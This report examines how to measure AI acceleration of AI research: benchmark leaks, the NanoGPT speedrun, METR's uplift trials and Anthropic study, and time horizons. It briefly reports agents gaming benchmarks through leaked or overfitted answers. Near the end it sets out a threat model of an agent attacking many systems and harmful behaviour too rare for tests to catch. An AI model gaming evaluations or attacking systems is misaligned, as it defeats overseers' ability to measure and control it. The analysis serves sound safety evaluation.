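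### Old problems, new tools and leaked answers

Two of the MLE-bench competitions, on recognising birdsong and whale calls, date from 2013. An agent can now start from neural networks already trained on large collections of sound, which the original entrants couldn't do. Beating their scores shows that the agent can use modern tools, but not that it is a better engineer than they were.

The agent may also have seen the solutions, because winners often publish their methods and code on Kaggle. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did no better in competitions whose web pages and discussions were more familiar to it. When they rewrote the descriptions to make the competitions harder to recognise, its medal rate was 8.4%, compared with 8.5% for the originals. Memorised solutions therefore had little effect on GPT-4o's results.

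That is weak reassurance about newer models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) cites audits of an agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements it had not been given. The agent's predecessor had never done so. The paper also found that some publicly available models could write out complete test questions and answers that weren't in their input.

Rebuilding the test sets introduced further errors. One competition asks which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, but the data includes the giver's username, if known, which reveals the outcome. OpenAI lists three more competitions whose files leak test answers or information close to them. It has postponed the corrections until the benchmark's second version to keep existing leaderboard entries comparable. Some researchers make their own repairs in the meantime. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*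 (2026) removed three of the leaks and restored missing data whose absence had made another competition harder than the original.

Four competitions are worth 5.3 percentage points, which is the difference between Pro² Agent's 24-hour and 48-hour results. A few leaks could therefore change the order of the leading systems, but they can't explain the rise from 17% to over 70%.

### How many attempts should count?

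When Chan and colleagues gave o1-preview eight attempts at each competition and counted the best, its medal rate doubled from 16.9% to 34.1%. Human competitors also get repeated attempts, since Kaggle often lets them submit five times a day and see a provisional score each time. But counting the best of eight assumes that someone can tell which attempt is best, and an agent working alone would have to choose without seeing the test scores.

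Extra attempts seem to matter less for some recent agents. In *ScienceFlow* (2026), the medal rate averaged 70.2% over three runs and rose only to 72.0% when a medal in any of the three runs counted as success.

Practice can improve an agent's results much more than repetition. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) tested an agent that stores reusable skills as it works. On the 22 easiest competitions, it won medals in 40.9% when it started with no stored skills and in 77.3% after several phases of building up skills. This is a fair way to improve an agent, since human competitors also learn from experience, but only the 40.9% figure describes how well the agent does the first time it attempts these problems.

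### The NanoGPT speedrun

Kaggle competitions end, so agents compete against old scores, but the NanoGPT speedrun is still running. In this public contest, volunteers compete to find the fastest way to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy at predicting text, using eight H100 processors. They can change almost anything about the training method. METR (2026) counted 77 successive records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

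The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to real AI research than most competitions. One early record introduced Muon, a new method for updating a model's weights during training, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. But the speedrun's 124-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and some tricks that speed up its training may not work on larger models.

The contest's first 20 records mostly applied or adapted techniques from elsewhere, while a third of the later ones introduced new ideas. Imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted ones for 3.0-fold and invented ones for 1.6-fold. An agent could therefore contribute a lot to a contest like this by applying published methods, especially early on.

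Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions shallow to moderate in originality, but many recent human records were similar, and four are too few to show a difference between agents and people. The public record also leaves out failed attempts, the agents' computing costs and how much direction people gave them. METR therefore had to run the agents itself to compare them with people.

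### Comparing what people and agents spend

METR (2026) used the speedrun to calculate the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same gain. It first had to estimate what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that cut training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. A language model estimated 10 hours per 1% from the code and discussions. Its estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own, so METR scaled the model's estimates up to about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

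If an agent achieves a speed-up of g(x) percent after spending x dollars, its expenditure horizon is the value of x at which

g(x) = x / 2,500

METR started six models from record 78 and let each spend up to about $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, the level of spending at which it and people would each have gained about 1.3%. By the end of its run it had gained about 1.5%, while people would have gained about 4% for the same $10,000. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent improvements disappeared when METR reran the code.

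The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's estimate of the human cost is probably too low because it leaves out background thinking and discussion. One contributor reported about 500 hours of this, or about 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The six records took 24 hours on average, so counting such time could double the human cost and lengthen the agents' horizons. METR also left out the contributors' computing costs, but these were only a few hundred dollars per record.

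The agents' gains were also worth less than they appeared, because the speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only the changes that provided about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 rewrote how training data is loaded, which the maintainer praised. But it also froze part of the network just before the end of training, which the maintainer rejected as too closely fitted to the contest's exact target.

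Prior knowledge could have inflated the agents' results. In earlier runs from record 12, Claude Opus 4.7 recalled and applied improvements that people had made later. METR therefore started the main runs from a more recent record, number 78, and checked that none of the models knew what came next. This is an advantage over Kaggle, where the winning solutions have been public for years. However, record 78 already included work by AI agents, which may have left fewer easy improvements to find.

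The Decoder points out that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so newer models may do much better. The method assumes that agents run out of improvements sooner than people do. An agent whose progress stayed ahead of human progress at every budget would have no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this happened across frontier AI research, the research would count as automated under many definitions.

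### What a medal or rating supports

Chan and colleagues expected that a model able to solve a large fraction of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. Results from 2026 only partly support this. An agent using Claude Opus 4.7 won medals in 70.7% of the competitions. The model's successor, Opus 4.8, did all the engineering in the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Opus 4.8 also gained only about 1.5% on the speedrun.

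A Kaggle competition supplies a clear problem, clean data and a measure of success. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real research often includes working these out. A high medal rate is good evidence that an agent can build and improve a working system after someone else has done that work. A Codeforces rating is evidence of a narrower skill, solving short programming problems whose answers a program can check. Neither shows that an agent can choose a worthwhile question or recognise when its evidence is too weak.

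Low scores can be more informative than high ones. An agent that rarely wins medals, even with good scaffolding and plenty of time, is unlikely to manage research in which the problem is unclear and the data is messy. In 2024, a medal rate of 17% on MLE-bench gave some reassurance, though later gains from scaffolding show that testers could easily have overestimated how much. Now that the medal rate is 76%, the benchmark no longer gives that reassurance. The speedrun can still measure further progress, because agents have to improve on the current record instead of matching scores that people set years ago.

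## When does AI research call for an uplift measurement after all?

Kaggle medals and contest ratings measure what an agent can do on its own. AI companies also use their models to assist their own staff, which can also speed up AI research. Suppose a laboratory's 100 researchers finish 100 projects a year. The laboratory would finish 200 if AI assistants doubled each researcher's output, or if the researchers worked as before and agents finished another 100 projects by themselves.

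If an agent can finish research projects alone, it has automated some of the research, and tests of agents working alone should reveal this. But an assistant that doubles people's output accelerates research without automating it, and might still fail every one of those tests. Measuring its effect requires an uplift study with experts instead of novices, and the risk depends on how fast the whole organisation works.

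This kind of acceleration matters for safety because dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner and leave less time for testing, whoever does the research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### A trial in which AI slowed people down

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects that most of them had known for years. The developers listed 246 tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, and compared how long the two sets of tasks took. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

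Hong and colleagues had randomised people in their biology trial, but METR randomised tasks, so each developer worked both with and without AI. With only 16 developers, comparing one half with the other would have mixed up the effect of AI with differences in how fast they worked.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR's later summary (2026). Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

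This result covers early-2025 tools and a small group of developers who knew their code unusually well, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is likely to matter for longer, because they were experts at the work, had just finished it, and still got the direction of the effect wrong.

### When developers won't work without AI

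METR started a second trial in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
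| 47 new developers, second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. But the two intervals for the original developers barely overlap, which suggests that AI had become more useful to them. METR believes the true speed-up was larger than these figures and treats them as only very weak evidence of its size.

The main problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. More of them declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to decline.

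A hypothetical developer has eight tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. But if the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks, to avoid the risk of spending 20 hours on a task without AI, the trial measures a saving of only 10%. One participant described avoiding tasks for this reason.

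Randomisation can't correct this, because it only makes the two conditions comparable among the tasks that developers submit. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when METR assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Even accurate hours would not have measured differences in quality, since some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.

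The novices in the biology trial gave up much less by working without AI, because few of them were used to a faster way of doing laboratory work. For programmers, working without AI in the control group becomes more unpleasant as the tools improve. An uplift trial is therefore hardest to run when the uplift is large, at least with people who already depend on the tools.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept the control condition. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which tasks to submit, but it would remove the familiar projects that made the first trial realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce this selection of tasks, but more developers would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

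### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys are much easier to run because they need no control group. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents' median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. They estimated that it made them 3 times as fast. The two can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, AI might cut the time needed to make a chart from two hours to ten minutes, a twelvefold speedup, but the chart adds little value if nobody needed it.

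When asked the same question about three dates, respondents gave 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. In March 2025, however, AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial. Both results could be right, because the survey covered different people and asked about value, while the trial measured speed. But METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, and METR suspects this is because they had the trial in mind.

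Anthropic's staff have given far higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

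### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure Anthropic's gain directly. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing, headcount, code and spending on AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

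The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI developed to combine many benchmark results into one score per model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The ratio depends on which models METR includes. Anthropic earlier reported 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gives 1.4, for which METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

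METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so progress on open-ended work may have sped up less.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and calls the figure uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in the rate of progress, not of the research itself. If the earlier rate is 1 and the present rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share of it is 0.72. Without AI's contribution the rate would be 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). With the same 80% share,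 AI would make progress about 1.2 times as fast if the present rate were 1.3, and about 2.1 times as fast if it were 3. These figures exclude any help that AI already gave before October 2025, because that help is part of the earlier rate.

Estimating that share is much harder than measuring the change in pace. METR compared Anthropic with its own past because there is no company with the same staff, computers and ideas but no AI. The developer trial assigned AI to tasks at random, so other influences should have affected the tasks with and without AI about equally. At Anthropic, anything else that changed after October 2025 could also have affected the pace.

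METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks other factors besides AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when it began. Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the study, that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

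In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a cause that could have lasted, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train models that reason before they answer. Progress in OpenAI's models also became about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training models this way, and coding agents were then too weak to be the reason. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit later. Epoch AI independently found that reasoning models improve roughly two to three times as fast as other models, which makes an effect of this size plausible.

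This is a serious objection to inferring AI's contribution from the benchmark trend. OpenAI's faster pace also continued long after 2024, so the fact that Anthropic's faster pace has continued doesn't show that AI is causing it. A further rise in the pace as Anthropic's models got better at research would be stronger evidence. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen again recently, but a year of new models is very little data to detect a second change.

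Other AI companies can't serve as a control group either. They use AI in their own research, so subtracting their progress from Anthropic's would remove part of the effect that METR wanted to measure. A company could get a better comparison by giving each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest. This would measure only the gain over the previous model, and the teams still waiting would get some of the benefit through shared code and ideas. But it would separate the model's effect from everything else that happened in the same month.

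### What Anthropic removed

METR's case for the 80% rests on more than the benchmark trend, but outsiders can't see most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Rodriguez, this included most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

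In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too, which is a reasonable concern. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. This gives the conclusions some support, because he has seen the data, but he is not independent.

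Even full publication wouldn't have settled the question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it all together. Others could largely repeat the measurement of 1.9 if they had the scores, but the 80% is an informed judgment by people with unusual access.

### Why a tenfold gain can less than double the whole

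If Anthropic's employees really are 12 times as productive, a company that improves its models only twice as fast seems to be wasting most of the gain. Amdahl's law explains why it may not be. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers that share a calculation among several processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

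S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent on programming. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, that half takes 5 days instead of 50, and the whole project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share is 2 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time at all |
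|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

A twelvefold speedup on about 55% of the work would double the overall pace. The poll and METR's estimate would therefore be compatible if employees were thinking mainly of the tasks for which they use AI. The remaining 45% might include waiting for experiments to finish, deciding what to try next and agreeing on plans with colleagues. This doesn't show that the poll was accurate, because employees who were exaggerating could have given the same answer.

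Counts of code raise a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to work out what the increase implies for research as a whole. He argues that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents raise a researcher's output more than twofold under every standard economic model he considered. He notes that others at METR disagree.

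His assumption about the value of code is the weak point. Suppose each research result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and nobody writes unneeded code. If programming used to take half of researchers' time, their code output could at most double, however fast they wrote it. For it to rise eightfold, programming would have had to take at least seven-eighths of their time. It probably didn't, so engineers must be writing code they once wouldn't have thought worth the effort, or using more lines to do the same job. Some of this extra code may be valuable, but the count doesn't measure how much.

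Amdahl's law also assumes that the part of the work that isn't sped up takes as long as before. In AI research, much of that part is computing time, and better-chosen experiments need less of it. On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the experts' results with less than half as much computing. If models give equally good advice on a company's real experiments, they will also shorten the part of the work that faster programming can't.

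### What uplift and agent tests each miss

In METR's agent tests in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour, yet in its developer trial from the same period, developers who could use the model took longer over their tasks. METR bases time horizons on people who are new to a project, whereas the developers in the trial knew their projects well, and this could explain much of the difference. A task that takes a newcomer an hour might take a maintainer only ten minutes. An agent could then complete the task without saving the maintainer any time, because the maintainer would still have to write the instructions and check the result.

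Agent tests can also make a model look less useful than it is. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed as independent researchers, but they completed all the engineering. A researcher who chose the data and experiments and left the rest to the agent might have saved weeks, and only a comparison of researchers with and without AI could measure that saving. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic could reach that threshold through such gains while its agents still fail at independent research.

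Measured acceleration, however, doesn't show what would happen if people stepped back. METR concluded that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, and that it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Such a company still depends on its researchers, who can notice a problem and stop. If agents could do the research alone, the company could add workers by buying more computers, and perhaps nobody would follow each step. The benchmark trend could show the same doubling in both cases, so testers need to know what agents can finish without help.

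People's reluctance to give up AI is also less of a problem for agent tests than for uplift trials, because testers can reuse old human times for new models. But human baselines for new tasks will become harder to collect. Professionals who have used AI assistants for years may refuse to work without them. Others may have become slower at working unaided, which would make the tasks look longer than they would have in 2025.

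## Do results on timed tasks carry over to real work and real incidents?

METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can understand them and a program can score them. Most real work doesn't come in that form, and neither does a cyberattack. A time horizon could therefore greatly overstate what an agent can do at a company, and could miss abilities that matter in an attack.

### How METR's tasks differ from real ones

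Kwa and colleagues listed five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the list as a reason to distrust the results. Each difference can make the tasks easier for agents than real ones, but it can also hide an advantage that agents have in real work.

| Feature of METR's tasks | How real tasks can be harder | How real tasks can be easier |
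|---|---|---|
| A program scores the result | Someone has to judge quality, and the goal may be unclear | A person may accept a useful partial result |
| No other agents take part | Competitors and defenders react | Agents can share findings and divide the work |
| Few tasks limit resources | Wasted time or money can end the project | An agent may obtain more resources than a test allows |
| Few mistakes are costly | One wrong command can destroy data or raise an alarm | An agent may get many more tries |
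| Little changes unless the agent acts | Code, prices and plans change during the work | A useful opportunity may turn up |

Lee points out further complications in workplaces, where tasks often depend on one another, goals can change partway through a project, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

Automatic scoring probably makes agents look better than they are. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* argues that a program can score a problem only if someone already knows what a solution looks like, and that such problems tend to be easier than others. AI companies can also train models on them. METR accepts the point about training in its note on the method's limits. Test designers could fully avoid overestimating real performance only by building exercises more realistic than the ones companies use for training, and METR says this is hard.

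### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much such differences matter. They listed 16 features that make a task "messy", such as an environment that changes by itself or mistakes that can't be undone. They counted how many each task had, leaving out tasks that take people less than a minute. After adjusting for task length, they found that models' success rates fell by about 8% for each extra feature.

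The average task had only 3.2 of the 16 messiness features, and none had more than eight. The team estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. If success kept falling at the same rate with each added feature, the success rate on such a project would be less than half what its length alone would predict, but the suite has no tasks messy enough to check this.

Witkin emphasises that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. He thinks METR could have made this its main result, since these tasks are closer to real engineering. The result is a fair warning about the models in the study, which were released by early 2025, but it doesn't describe later models. A raw success rate also doesn't separate the effect of messiness from the effect of task length.

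METR's trend holds up better than its individual horizons, because success rose at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner tasks. In the discussion below *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, one reader defends METR on these grounds, and another replies that the suite has no very messy tasks. The similar trends make it reasonable to expect progress on moderately messy work, but they are much weaker evidence about work such as running a research programme.

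### Code that passes tests but that maintainers reject

METR has also compared automatic scoring with the judgment of people who know a project. In 2025, it gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was good enough to add to the projects without changes. Common faults were missing tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. METR estimated that even the passing solutions needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a developer's time, about a third of what the whole task would have taken.

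In a larger comparison from March 2026, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to issues in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. They also accepted only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had adopted, and METR adjusted its estimate of one half to account for this.

The agents in these comparisons couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human contributor normally would. The rejections therefore show that the code was unfinished, but not that the agents couldn't have finished it.

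A stricter standard for success can greatly shorten an agent's time horizon. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, the agent could never succeed more than 50% of the time, so its 50% horizon would be zero, even though it could still save developers a good deal of work.

### Witkin's objections to the tasks and the human times

Some of METR's tasks may have been in models' training data. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the time-horizon study. Eleven had published solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. A model that has memorized a solution can pass the task without working it out. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about five hours shorter when Barry used only private tasks, but memorized solutions may not have been the cause.

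Witkin also objects that METR found its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks and had only about three successful times per task. He is right that such a sample can't represent all software engineers, but it's unclear which way this biases the results. If METR's contacts are faster than most engineers, its estimates of task length are too short, and AI models look less capable than they are.

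Witkin's complaint about hourly pay is less convincing. He argues that paying baseliners $50 to $100 an hour rewarded them for working slowly, but METR also paid bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Suppose someone earns $80 an hour on a task that takes baseliners two hours on average. The success bonus is half the hourly rate times the average time, or $80, and the bonus for being fastest is another $160. Someone who finishes first in 1.5 hours earns $360, while someone who stretches the work to three hours earns $320. A person with no chance of being fastest does gain from an extra hour, but would usually earn more by starting another task.

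### Success rates inside OpenAI

Records of what agents do for a company's own staff avoid many of these problems, because nobody designed the work as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, includes such records for January to July. In the November edition, agents' estimated success rate without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

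Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the November data.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
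| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

The data in OpenAI's September report come from real work, but an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the report left out cases with an uncertain outcome. Task difficulty was an estimate of how long a human would take. OpenAI didn't time people on these tasks, so its human times are less reliable than METR's measured ones.

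Researchers also chose which tasks to give the agents, and OpenAI warns that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of delegated tasks, and coding makes up the rest, overall success rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. But researchers may also trust agents with harder work as they improve, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the progress.

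A model that needs help can still be useful. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes a small internal survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

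### Is the gap really thirtyfold?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses such company data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do. He puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer.

METR didn't measure those longer horizons. Naam estimated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five extra points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon. If the rule is off by five points for the newest models, the gap at OpenAI could be about 16 or 66 instead of 33.

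The 16-minute estimate is also partly a reconstruction, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. He says the uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

As a rough check, METR's curve can be drawn through OpenAI's published averages of 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours, where the times are the geometric midpoints of the two ranges. The curve crosses 80% at about 16 minutes, which agrees with Naam's figure even without an adjustment, though two broad averages determine a curve only loosely. The curve for March crosses at about 13 minutes, so on this estimate the 80% horizon hardly grew in seven months. This fits Naam's claim that progress inside OpenAI is much slower than the forecasts.

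By contrast, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend.

The 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to a task's length. If some requests were impossible for any agent, the success rates on the rest must have been higher. The table shows the calculation for different shares of impossible requests, assuming the same share in March and October.

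| Impossible requests | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time | Gap from the nine-hour projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 32 times |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months | 20 times |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months | 12 times |

If 20% of requests are impossible, the slow growth disappears, but a large gap remains. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row is most accurate.

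Defenders of time horizons can explain much of the remaining gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its small comparison they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers working on code they know, a nine-hour METR task might count as only half an hour to two hours at OpenAI. Naam acknowledges that METR expected a difference of up to about tenfold, but says his gap is much larger. However, a tenfold difference would leave only a factor of two unexplained if 10% of requests were also impossible. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take, so it's unclear how much of this correction applies.

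METR also said in its note, published months before Naam's post, that a time horizon doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task. This is a good defence of METR, but not of forecasters who treat a horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. The company data are strong evidence against that interpretation, even though the factor of 33 is too uncertain to use as a correction.

### How reliable does an agent have to be?

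Marcus calls a 50% success rate a low bar. He also objects that METR's graph covers only software tasks, and that engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years.

Whether 50% is too low depends on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose a researcher can do a task in three hours or try an agent that succeeds 46% of the time. If writing the instructions and checking the result take half an hour, trying the agent first takes 2.1 hours on average, because the researcher still has to do the task after 54% of attempts. If the instructions and checking take an hour and a half, the average is 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task without the agent.

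The time people spend supervising agents doesn't necessarily fall in proportion as the agents improve. In its note, METR warns that an agent which needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention could take longer. METR also says that some tasks aren't worth automating unless the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time.

In May 2026, Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would complete fewer than 20% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps fewer than 10%. In July, the best published result was 15.8%, from the newer Fable 5. Marcus was right that a long time horizon on software tasks didn't mean agents could do most freelance work.

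He also suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from the models. This matters more for predicting the gains from larger models than for judging present risks, since an agent acting outside human control could use the same tools.

### Many tries at many targets

An agent doing assigned work must complete a particular task to someone else's standard. An agent attacking computers may have much more freedom, because it can choose among many targets, use whichever weakness it finds, and leave behind code that no maintainer would accept.

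Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of breaking into each of 200 unrelated systems. By the usual standards it is very unreliable, but it has a 98% chance of getting into at least one. If every failed attempt also has a 1% chance of exposing the whole operation, the agent still has about a two in three chance of getting in before anyone stops it. Real defenders might do much better, particularly if one company's warning protects the rest.

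METR's scale measures a task by how long it takes a person, so it also leaves out how fast an agent works. A security team that reviews its alerts every morning may interrupt a person whose attack takes two working days, but an agent that does the same work in an hour could finish before the first review.

The number of agents also matters, but a time horizon describes one agent's chance of completing a task and stays the same however many copies a company runs. According to iXBT, agents at OpenAI worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day in October, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16.

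### Capability and propensity

Even a very capable agent causes no deliberate harm unless it tries to do something harmful. A simple formula separates the two:

expected incidents = N × q × s

Here N is the number of runs, q is the chance that an agent attempts a harmful action in a run, and s is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Timed tasks provide evidence only about s. With a million runs, one attempt per 10,000 runs and a 20% success rate, there would be 20 incidents. There would be 40 if agents became capable enough to succeed twice as often, and two if they instead made a tenth as many attempts. If the number of runs grew elevenfold, as agents' working time per researcher did at OpenAI, there would be 220 incidents with no change in the agents.

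A task suite is also too small to find rare behavior. METR's 228 tasks, with eight attempts at each, give 1,824 runs. If an agent does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, testers would have only about a one in six chance of seeing it. A company with a million similar runs would expect to see it a hundred times.

Propensity also varies with the situation. An agent working on a self-contained programming task may have no opportunity to reach another company's computers, so its good behavior there is weak evidence of what it would do with network access and a strong reason to use it.

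### The Hugging Face incident

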